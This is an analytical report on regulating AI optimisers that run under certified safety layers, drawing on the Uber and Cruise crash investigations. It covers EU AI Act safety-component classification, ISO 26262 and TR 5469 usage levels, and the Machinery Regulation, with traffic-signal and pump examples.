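4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and reached 7.7 mph.
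5. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software never recognised that someone was under the car. Without the wheel slip, the car might have driven on for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed emergency crews. But pulling over is dangerous when a person is under the car, so neither stopping in the lane nor pulling over was safe in every situation. Choosing correctly depended on identifying what the car had hit, and the perception system had just got that wrong.

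A monitor can choose correctly only if the two situations produce different readings. Here they did, because a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. Koopman argues that once the car had probably hit a pedestrian, it should have waited for its remote assistants before moving. They connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, which is acceptable even if most such stops turn out to be unnecessary. Cruise later updated the software and issued a recall.

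Koopman and Exponent differ about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. It had tracked her as she stopped in the other driver's path, and 4.8 seconds before impact its predictions were consistent with a collision between her and that driver's vehicle. The software did not consider that possibility. RSS would also have missed it, because RSS compares each road user only with the car it protects.

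Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system reported none in Tempe. An integrity level that limits how often equipment breaks would not have covered either case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about ISO 26262, that a car can make a dangerous decision even when its electronics work perfectly.

### What separate sensing and restricted routes can achieve

**Diverse sensors.** Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Suppose each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000. If the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can test each subsystem separately with about 100,000 hours of recordings, which is practical. But if 1% of one subsystem's errors also affect the other, they fail together once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times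 as often. Fog, darkness or an unusual posture could easily cause that much overlap.

Extra sensors also don't help if the software misinterprets what they detect. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but its software made an error when it combined their data and predicted a path.

**Separate perception.** A checker with its own software can avoid errors of that kind, especially if its task is simpler. It only has to detect that something is in the way, not whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. The Cruise car did this to some extent. It had stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably, but it detected occupied space ahead and began to brake a quarter of a second before impact. The braking didn't depend on recognising a person, though it came too late to avoid her.

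Letting either of two channels trigger the brakes causes more false alarms. Suppose each channel misses one hazard in 1,000 and brakes for nothing once in 100 hours, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger the brakes, together they miss one hazard in a million but brake for nothing once in 50 hours. If both have to agree, false alarms become very rare, but they miss about one hazard in 500. Uber's one-second delay was also an attempt to reduce false alarms, but it used up most of the time left for braking. When engineers divide integrity levels between two channels, the credit they can give the second also depends on how independent the two really are.

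A company can restrict its cars to mapped streets, low speeds and good weather. Lower speed helps most directly. At 25 mph, Uber's car would have needed about 15 metres to stop instead of 38. The software recognised the danger at about 22 metres, so at that speed the car could have stopped in time if it had braked at once.

Restricting a car to familiar streets helps less. Uber already limited its car to mapped routes, a top speed of 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so the developers knew the road well, but a pedestrian could still cross where they didn't expect one. A restricted area also makes the car depend on its map, and a map error helped cause the San Francisco car to start moving again.

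## The EU AI Act: is the bounded optimiser a safety component?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Companies may sell high-risk systems in the EU only if the systems meet detailed requirements. Whether a program that controls traffic or equipment is high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a safety component, meaning roughly that it has a safety function or that its failure endangers somebody. An optimiser under a certified safety layer is hard to classify because the layer is there to stop the optimiser's failures from endangering anyone.

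### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product or because of its use.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are safety components of products regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or that are such products themselves. These laws deal with lifts, toys, gas appliances, pressure equipment, vehicles, aircraft and other goods. In both cases, the route applies only if an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

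The use route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list concerns AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A traffic optimiser normally comes under this route.

Aircraft, trains and cars come under the product route, but they fall under Section B of Annex I, so only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. The laws for each sector are due to adopt matching requirements. In July 2026, legislators moved machinery to Section B as well. Annex III does not list chemical plants, so in the EU a program like the one that controls the distillation column in Yokkaichi would be high-risk only if it were part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

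### The amended definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component. According to its recitals (the explanatory statements at the start of the law), the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk and was too unclear to be applied by providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed.

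Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

- **Safety-function test:** its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- **Failure test:** its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Both tests were in the 2024 text, and the amendment added an explanation of "safety function". A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area meets the safety-function test. A program that shortens queues at a junction does not, so its status depends on the failure test.

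The European Parliament and Council also added two paragraphs to Article 6 that deal directly with optimisers. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar functions. Article 6(1b) brings back any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The exclusion applies throughout the Act, so both paragraphs matter for traffic and power grids as well as products.

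A provider therefore can't avoid high-risk status just by showing that its program exists to save time or energy. It also has to show that a failure would not be dangerous.

The new paragraphs leave a gap for systems that endanger only property. Suppose an AI program controls a data centre's cooling, and its worst failure would ruin the servers without hurting anyone. Under Article 3(14) alone, it would be a safety component because its failure would endanger property. Article 6(1a) may exclude it as an optimiser, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion, because it mentions only health and safety. A court could still interpret Article 6(1b) as covering property, but the literal wording favours excluding the optimiser.

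### When the rules apply

The new definition in Article 3 has been law since the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 6. It will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also forecasts that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

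Systems already on the market get a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities, which would include most traffic optimisers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until then, a provider that regularly retrains its program needs to know whether retraining counts as a change of design. The same question arises under the Act's rules on modified systems.

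### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026, seven weeks before legislators adopted the amendment, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as their part on general principles states. But national authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, advises companies that depart from the guidelines to keep a file explaining why.

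The same guide and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, report that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

The draft still quotes the old definition, but the consultation text, in a copy hosted by BSA, a software industry group, states that the draft takes the planned changes into account. The draft's explanation of a safety function is almost the same as the one legislators adopted in July. However, it does not discuss Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), an omission that matters most for infrastructure.

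### Gas burners, lifts and lane assistance

For products, the European Commission applies both tests. Its closest example to a bounded optimiser is an AI program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The program is meant to save energy, so it has no safety function. But it is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a failure of the program could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A program that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

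The condition about the appliance's design supports the separation argument. Suppose a boiler has an independent device that cuts off the gas when the flame burns badly. A failure of the AI then shuts the boiler down instead of poisoning the household, so the manufacturer can argue that the AI is not a safety component. The European Commission also requires the failure to be more than "a theoretical possibility" and to endanger someone or something in the context of the product.

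It gives no figure for what counts as theoretical. Suppose the AI produces a dangerous flame once in 100 years and the cut-off misses one such event in 1,000. One boiler would then endanger its household once in 100,000 years, which sounds theoretical, but if the manufacturer sells a million boilers, this would happen ten times a year.

Other examples are less favourable to the provider. The European Commission counts an AI lane assistant as a safety component, even if the carmaker offers it for comfort, because the assistant could steer the car into a collision. The Commission does not consider whether the driver could overrule the system. An AI program that controls when lift doors close also counts, although its purpose may be to move people efficiently. So does a program that aims a farm sprayer to save chemicals, because it might not account for people nearby.

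Most AI in thermostats, washing machines and refrigerators is not a safety component, because its failure would normally cause only inconvenience. Some consumer products also fail the condition that an outside body must assess the product. For example, manufacturers can check the electrical safety of radio equipment themselves. The condition is still met if manufacturers can skip the outside body only by following official standards. The amended Act confirms that these manufacturers can still skip it in this way after a high-risk classification.

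### A narrower test for infrastructure

For infrastructure, the European Commission mainly considers whether the AI system itself has a protective function. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting abnormal operation or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs do not count as safety components.

This narrower test leaves out dangerous failures. Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used" as safety components, which may explain the test, since nobody intends an optimiser to be one. But Article 6(1) uses the same phrase for products, and there the Commission includes an optimiser whose failure could poison a household. Article 6(1b) contains no exception for infrastructure, which makes the narrower test harder to defend. Unless the Commission changes this part of the guidelines, the final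 version will conflict with the amended Act.

Paragraph 186 of the draft comes closest to the separation argument. In it, the European Commission writes that anyone assessing an infrastructure system should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. The Commission does not explain how much weight to give the backup or how reliable it has to be, so a provider could use the paragraph to claim credit for a few lines of untested code as well as for a certified conflict monitor.

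Two of the Commission's examples use similar reasoning. A program that forecasts electricity demand is not a safety component because other systems handle the core safety functions. A program that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not one either, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. But both programs only inform people. None of the excluded examples for traffic, gas, heating or electricity controls the infrastructure directly, so they only weakly support excluding a program that does.

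The examples are also inconsistent, so providers can't safely rely on a single one. The European Commission lists anomaly detection in electricity grid operation as a safety component when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when a human operator checks the results. In practice, one program could fit both descriptions. The Commission also counts a live translation tool for transport staff as a safety component, but not a forecast whose errors could affect grid stability.

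### When the safety layer also uses AI

In paragraph 75, the European Commission says the law treats several AI systems as one if they form a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless on their own. Providers cannot rely on exemptions for individual parts if the whole serves a high-risk purpose.

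A traffic optimiser under a conventional controller does not fit this description, because the controller uses a table and timers and is not an AI system. There is also less reason to suspect circumvention, because the controller actually reduces the risk. If instead a learned vision model decides whether a pedestrian has left the crossing, and the optimiser then chooses the next green, both parts are AI and the Commission would probably assess them together. The vision model would also meet the safety-function test on its own, because its purpose is to protect pedestrians.

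Paragraph 76 allows exemptions for functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system. A program that produces monthly traffic statistics could qualify. The optimiser's requests go straight to the controller, so separating the two computers would not make the optimiser separable in this sense.

### Only some road authorities count

The use route has a further limit, since the European Commission would treat an infrastructure system as high-risk only if a critical entity uses it. A critical entity is an organisation that an EU country has identified as essential under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. For road traffic, these entities are certain road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems.

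As a result, the same program could be high-risk in one city but not in the next, even if the junctions are identical. The definition of road traffic services also excludes public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity, and a small town could argue that it is one of them. A badly timed crossing is as dangerous to a pedestrian in a small town as in a capital, but the limit concentrates the rules on places where a failure could disrupt society on a large scale, which is the purpose the Commission gives for the category.

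A provider may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because that status can be confidential. The European Commission suggests that providers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that customers can demand this in a contract without revealing their status.

### Traffic lights in the draft

The European Commission gives three examples that bear on traffic optimisers:

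| System | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It controls or limits possible physical harm to road users |
| An intelligent traffic control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority | Yes | It prevents accidents, and a malfunction could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or make crashes more likely |
| A platform that analyses traffic flow | No | It provides insights but does not directly trigger changes that may affect safety |

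The last category would cover advisory programs such as Google's Green Light, and also the Michigan system as long as staff enter its timings by hand. A similar system in the EU could move from the last row of the table to the first if its team started to reprogram the signals remotely, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

The Commission's reason for the first example does not describe a bounded optimiser well, because it omits the certified controller, which is what limits the physical harm at most junctions. The second example closely resembles the Dutch control application, but the Commission credits the AI with preventing collisions between crossing streams of traffic, which the controller does in the Netherlands.

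### The argument for the bounded optimiser

A provider could argue as follows that its optimiser is not a safety component:

1. The optimiser's purpose is to reduce delay, so it has no safety function.
2. The certified controller carries out only requests that respect its limits, whatever the optimiser asks for.
3. The failure test is about what would happen at a junction with the controller in place.
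4. No request within the controller's limits endangers anyone.
5. The optimiser's failure therefore would not endanger health and safety, so the optimiser is not a safety component.

A provider's own advertising can undermine the claim that the optimiser has no safety function. The European Commission takes a system's intended purpose from its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. NoTraffic advertises less red-light running, and SWARCO suggests using sensors to hold back traffic while somebody is still crossing. A general claim that smoother traffic is safer may not amount to a safety function, but protecting a slow pedestrian almost certainly does. The provider could move the pedestrian feature into a separate module that can only lengthen the clearance time. That module would be a safety component if it used AI, while the optimiser would keep its purely commercial purpose.

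The premise about the controller's protection is strongest where the AI and the controller are separate, as in the Dutch design, and weaker if the AI can change the conflict matrix. Even a good controller sometimes fails and lights conflicting greens, but the optimiser hardly affects how often that happens. The European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and by that standard an optimiser that leaves this rate unchanged does not add to the danger.

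The main legal dispute is whether the failure test takes the safety layer into account. The gas-burner example, paragraph 186 and the wording of Article 6(1b), which refers to what a failure *would* do, all suggest that it does. If the test ignored safeguards, an AI program that chooses the water temperature in a washing machine would count as a safety component, because it could scald someone or start a fire if nothing else limited the heater. Yet the Commission places most such programs outside the definition.

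The traffic-light example, however, suggests that an optimiser can be a safety component even when a separate controller limits what it can do. European controllers built to EN 12675 already have to guard against conflicting greens. If that protection were enough to exclude an optimiser, the Commission's example would apply to hardly any junction in the EU. A provider could plausibly reply that the Commission seems to have overlooked the controller, since the Commission's reasons concern AI that itself protects road users. The example is also only a non-binding draft. Still, a national authority is unlikely to ignore an example that names the provider's product.

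The case for counting the safeguards is stronger overall, because the Act regulates danger to people, and a request the controller rejects endangers nobody. But this argument helps the provider only with the hazards the controller covers.

The claim that every permitted request is harmless is the weakest part of the argument, because a timing program can cause several kinds of harm within the controller's limits.

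### The harms that remain

The table applies the failure test to those harms, assuming that a court would count the controller's protection.

| Result of a bad timing choice | Typical protection | Would the failure test be met? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | The controller blocks the request | Probably not |
| People wait so long that they cross on red | None in the Dutch controller | Probably |
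| Slow walkers are still crossing when traffic starts | Only the programmed minimum times | Probably |
| An ambulance is stuck in a queue | Priority at the next signal, but not for queues further back | Probably |
| Cars block the next junction | None unless the controller has an exit detector | Possibly |

Pedestrians and ambulances are the clearest cases. A pedestrian who is halfway across the road when cars get a green light is in physical danger, and the European Commission names the obstruction of emergency services as a direct risk to health and safety. A blocked junction is less clear, because the Commission does not count minor service problems as endangerment. It becomes a safety problem if other drivers hit the stationary cars or an ambulance can't get past.

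A provider has two further replies. One is that an optimiser that cuts a crossing's green to the legal minimum has done what its developers trained it to do, so there is no "failure or malfunctioning". But the European Commission includes incorrect outputs, drift and timing errors among failures. The farm sprayer also counts, although nothing in it breaks, because it might not account for people nearby. A timing program that ignores slow walkers has much the same fault.

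The reply is more convincing if the road authority deliberately chose the dangerous timing. Suppose engineers configure the optimiser to favour the main road and set no maximum waiting time. If the optimiser then keeps side-road traffic waiting, it is working as they configured it, and they are at least partly responsible.

Traffic engineers know that long waits lead people to cross on red, so a provider would struggle to call a resulting crash unforeseeable. The other reply is that the driver who runs the red light causes the crash, not the program that made the driver wait. The draft slightly supports this reply, because in it the European Commission excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. But that exclusion covers components meant to protect against other people, not programs that make other people's mistakes more likely.

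Under the amended law, an optimiser that controls traffic lights with only a conflict monitor to check it is probably a safety component, even though the monitor blocks its most dangerous requests. The provider would have a much better case that it isn't one if the controller's limits also covered waiting times, slow walkers and full roads. To keep ambulances from getting stuck in queues further back, the provider might have a separate, rule-based system control the whole route when an ambulance sets off.

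### The traffic sector's position

The traffic industry made a version of the separation argument before the Act was finished. In its 2023 position paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, TM2.0, a group of 42 public and private organisations within the European transport partnership ERTICO, proposed that regulators judge an AI system by its "functional space", the set of actions the system can actually trigger. People define this space, and they can check its safety without knowing how the AI works. For example, if a filter discards every proposed speed limit outside the range of 20 to 50 km/h, no AI fault can make the sign show 130 km/h.

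The group applied this idea to two kinds of traffic-light control:

| System | What limits the AI | Risk rating by TM2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI timing on safety-validated signal equipment | The equipment allows only non-conflicting states | Low |
| AI timing with no built-in safety mechanism | Nothing, so conflicting greens are possible | High |

This distinction is clearer than any in the Commission's draft, and it is based on the hazard instead of the program's purpose. But TM2.0 overstates the protection when it claims that validated equipment ensures "no risk", because the equipment rules out only conflicting green signals.

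The same weakness appears in the paper's example of adaptive speed limits, which TM2.0 rates as a medium risk because successive signs might show 110, 30, 110 and 30 km/h. Each number is permitted, but together they would make drivers brake and accelerate abruptly. TM2.0 proposes including the relation between neighbouring signs in the functional space. The same approach would work at junctions, where the space could include waiting times and the room left on the road ahead.

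The sector has since asked for more consultation. ERTICO's *White paper on perspectives on artificial intelligence* calls for special attention to traffic uses that the Act classes as high-risk. ERTICO also reports that TM2.0 sent an open letter to the EU's AI Office while the guidelines were still being prepared. The letter asked for a proportionate reading of risk that separates advisory tools from autonomous systems with safety-critical implications. The Commission's draft makes a similar distinction, but this does not help the bounded optimiser, which acts without waiting for a person. For that system, the sector would have done better to use the argument about functional space.

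### Views on the other side

CityClimAIte's *KI Verkehrsmanagement*, an Austrian factsheet on AI in public space, reaches the opposite conclusion about almost the same system. It describes a reinforcement-learning program that decides which signal groups should get green. The system carries out each decision only after a safety check has ruled out conflicting greens. The factsheet still considers a high-risk classification likely, because it assumes that control of the signal groups is a safety component.

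CityClimAIte bases its conclusion on the immediate danger to life if the control failed or two crossing streams had green at once. But its legal part does not consider the effect of the safety check described on the first page, which should prevent conflicting greens. A total failure of the optimiser need not be dangerous either, because the controller can switch to a fixed plan. The conclusion may well be right, but the harms that the check does not prevent are better grounds for it. CityClimAIte also notes that its summary is not a complete legal assessment.

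The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group that responded to the Commission's consultation, objects more broadly. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises its view that several exclusions are too generous. The group argues that human oversight should not take a system out of the high-risk category, because people tend to trust a machine's output too much. Its examples come from education, welfare and migration, but applied to traffic signals, the argument would weaken the exclusion for flow analysis, because a program effectively controls the lights if tired engineers approve every timing plan it suggests.

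The European Commission accepts part of this point. It states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and that a provider can't avoid the rules just by adding a person to the process. But its reasoning on flow analysis relies on the program not triggering changes directly. The two positions are compatible only if the engineers actually examine the program's suggestions.

### What each answer requires

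If the optimiser is high-risk, its provider has to manage the product's specific risks, control the quality of its training data and write detailed technical documentation. The provider must then assess whether the system conforms, declare that it does, attach the CE mark and register the system (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). A traffic provider would do the assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. The provider would also have to monitor the system after sale.

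Risk management would be the most useful of these duties, because before installation the provider would have to look for dangers such as pedestrian crossing times that are too short, instead of relying on the controller's certificate. A city that already rechecks its minimum times whenever it connects a new optimiser would gain less.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties, including having competent people oversee it. Since nobody can approve every change of lights at a hundred junctions, a city could have staff watch for unusually long waits and let them switch any junction back to its fixed plan.

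If the optimiser is not a safety component, none of these high-risk duties applies. The controller must still meet its own standard, and road law still applies. The provider and the city must also support AI literacy among the staff who work with the system, because that duty covers AI systems at every level of risk.

Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk classification some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare a decision. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in a simplified form, and authorities can ask for the assessment. A live optimiser that chooses the green times does more than prepare a decision, so it is unlikely to qualify.

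For vehicles, aircraft, trains and machinery, a high-risk classification does not directly trigger most of these duties, which the European Parliament and Council leave to the laws for each sector. An uncertified speed optimiser on a train could therefore count as a safety component without its supplier having to follow the AI Act's full procedure.

Providers of traffic optimisers have until December 2027 to decide, but according to Data Protection Report, the documentation is harder to compile after development than during it. A supplier that sells the same program to large and small cities may find it simplest to meet the high-risk requirements everywhere.

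## Other ways to classify the combined system

Under the EU AI Act, an optimiser can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what its failure could do, and it is unclear how much the safety layer counts. A regulator could instead choose a single rule:

- The purpose rule classifies the AI by what its supplier intends it to do.
- The unprotected-failure rule classifies it by the worst its failure could do with no safety layer.
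- The protected-failure rule classifies it by the worst its failure could do with the safety layer in place.
- The whole-system rule gives every part of the combined system, including the AI, the level of the most critical function.

### One pump in two factories

Suppose an AI program controls a pump that supplies rinsing water to a bottling factory. To save money, it fills a pressurised tank when electricity is cheap and slows the pump when electricity is expensive. Above 12 bar, a pipe could burst and injure someone. A certified cut-off with its own pressure gauge stops the pump at 10 bar. The cut-off meets SIL 2, which allows it to fail in up to one emergency in 100.

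A chemical factory buys the same pump, program and cut-off. It also uses the water to cool a reactor, which has no other protection and can catch fire if the flow stops for a few minutes.

| Rule | Program in the bottling factory | Program in the chemical factory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not safety-related | Not safety-related |
| Unprotected failure | Safety-related | Safety-related |
| Protected failure | Not safety-related, if the cut-off is reliable enough | Safety-related |
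| Whole system | SIL 2 | SIL 2 or higher |

The purpose rule is the easiest to apply, because a regulator only has to read the supplier's documents. But it does not cover the reactor, since the program's purpose in both factories is to save money. It also encourages suppliers to relabel their systems, because deleting "prevents burst pipes" from a brochure changes the stated purpose without reducing the danger. The European Commission rates a provider's control over its system's purpose as high, and its control over the consequences of failure as lower. The rule can also be too strict, because an AI program that only gives staff an extra leak warning has a safety purpose even if the factory was safe enough without it.

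The unprotected-failure rule can be applied without evidence about the cut-off. The classification stays correct if somebody disconnects the safety layer, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking. Suppliers can also apply the rule without knowing what safety equipment their customers have. But a company gets no regulatory benefit from buying a certified cut-off, because the program is in the same class without one. The rule would also cover the AI in many household appliances, such as washing machines.

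Under the protected-failure rule, the answer depends on the factory. In the bottling factory, low flow only leaves the bottles dirty, so a burst pipe is the only danger. If the company accepts one burst in 1,000 years, the SIL 2 cut-off is enough if the program pushes the pressure to 10 bar no more than once in ten years. In the chemical factory, the cut-off doesn't protect against low flow, and it stops the cooling when it stops the pump. This rule fits the real danger best, but it needs the most evidence. A regulator who accepts the cut-off's certificate without listing the hazards will miss the danger of the reactor losing its cooling.

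The whole-system rule requires someone to assess the pump, the program and the cut-off together, which should reveal that the cut-off can stop the cooling. But it would also require the program in the bottling factory to meet SIL 2. Developers can't readily show that a neural network does, so the factory would probably have to give up the savings even though the cut-off already controls the danger.

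### How existing rules combine them

IEC 61508 applies the whole-system rule by default. If one system runs both safety software and other software, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they show that failures in the other software cannot affect the safety functions. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right, because they know their own design and a regulator does not.

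The AI Act mixes the purpose and failure rules. The Commission's draft leans towards the purpose rule for infrastructure, such as a public water supply, and comes close to the protected-failure rule for products, such as a gas boiler.

Carmakers use two of the rules in sequence. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and uses the label QM for functions that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers first grade each hazard without counting the safety mechanisms inside the system, as under the unprotected-failure rule. They may then divide a requirement between two parts of the design. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become:

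- two ASIL B requirements
- one ASIL C and one ASIL A
- one ASIL D and one QM.

The division is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. A single cause, such as a failed power supply, must not make both parts fail, and a fault in one must not spread to the other. Each part must also satisfy the original requirement on its own. Engineers still have to integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D, and the limits on random hardware failures stay the same.

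A learned driving program fits the division into ASIL D and QM, because its developer would struggle to show that a neural network meets even ASIL A. The checker then has to meet ASIL D on its own. If the planner and the checker share camera software, as in some designs, that software needs ASIL D as well.

### Usage levels for AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is an identical national edition. It suggests classifying AI by its relation to the safety function, which suits the pump well:

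| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions inside the safety system | AI decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | AI checks the cut-off's gauge for drift |
| B1 and B2 | Helps developers build the safety system | AI helps to write the cut-off's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The optimiser changes how often the cut-off acts |
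| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A fixed limiter keeps the optimiser far below 10 bar |

A second scale describes how well engineers can assure the AI itself. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology meets them partly and needs additional methods. No adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III.

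At Level D, developers can use any class of AI under existing standards, and the AI may keep learning in service. At Level C, it may learn only during development, and a Class III model has no known route to acceptance. The separation argument would put the pump optimiser at Level D. But TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and an optimiser that runs close to the limit raises that rate.

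TR 5469 also gives a hypervisor as an example of the separation that Level D requires. A hypervisor, like the one in the pendulum and rover experiments, can stop faulty AI software from interfering with the monitor's memory or processor, but it does not stop the AI from pushing the pressure up to the cut-off. To justify Level D, the factory would also need the fixed limiter, or some other control that keeps the demand rate from depending on the AI.

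Developers can easily overlook this, as the first applications show. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will spread, so operators can act before it reaches a flammable concentration. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI, although both can use the same sensors.

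Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at Level D because it is not part of the shutdown. But they designed it to help operators avoid shutdowns, and so to lower the demand rate, which puts it at Level C by TR 5469's example. The choice matters because, as they point out, Level D also permits online updating. A lower demand rate is good for safety, but a poor update could raise the rate again, and anyone who had counted on the lower rate would then need a more reliable shutdown.

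The AI Act's purpose test would lead to yet another classification. The system has a safety function in the Act's sense because its forecasts are meant to help prevent harm, even though its developers consider it separate from the safety function under TR 5469.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page on Part 1, it will cover AI inside safety functions as well as conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and developers are to use it with existing safety standards. The ISO/IEC project record for Part 3, which contains examples, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

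### Machinery that learns

Factory machines sold in the EU must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), from 20 January 2027. The regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must have a safety function, its failure must endanger people, it must be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it. The pump optimiser has no safety function, so it is not a safety component under this law in either factory.

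The Machinery Regulation still restricts what the optimiser may do, and in effect requires a safety envelope without first classifying the AI. Manufacturers must design control systems so that errors in their logic do not lead to hazardous situations. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The optimiser may therefore learn new pump speeds but not raise the cut-off pressure.

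Whether an outside body must help assess the safety layer depends on how the layer works. A manufacturer can assess a conventional logic unit for safety functions itself if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If the safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must take part. When such a system is built into a machine, this requirement applies "in respect only of those systems", so the rest of the machine does not need the same procedure. This is close to the separation argument, because the strictest checks apply only to the safety layer.

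The law does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers much more than many engineers assume. If it covered only systems that learn in service, a manufacturer could train a neural network, freeze it and use it as a cut-off without the mandatory outside assessment, even though freezing the network would not make its mistakes easier to find. An official guide should help clarify the term. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions reports that one working group is dealing with AI-powered safety functions and another with changes to existing machines.

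In 2026, the European Parliament and Council decided that most AI requirements for machinery will come from the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, reproduces the new provisions. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards.

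The AI Act's classification still determines which machines the new requirements cover. An ordinary pump is not on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need special assessment, so the optimiser would probably not be high-risk by this route, even in the chemical factory, where its failure could cause a fire.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the move leaves workers in a "two-year limbo", because the Machinery Regulation does not yet have an equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data. The gap is real, but the move did not cause most of it, since the AI Act's own rules for products will not apply before August 2028 either. The move itself would reduce workers' protection if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements.

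### When a change should reopen the assessment

Whatever rule a regulator chooses, the answer can become out of date. For the pump, a short calculation shows which changes matter. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, and the pump takes 2 seconds to stop. The highest pressure is then

$$p_{\max} = p_{\text{cut-off}} + r\,t_{\text{stop}} = 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 11 \text{ bar},$$

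which is below the 12 bar that the pipes can withstand.

| Change | Effect | Reopen the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the AI, with the same inputs, outputs and limits | The peak stays at 11 bar, but the cut-off may act more often | Only if the cut-off acts more often than the safety study assumed |
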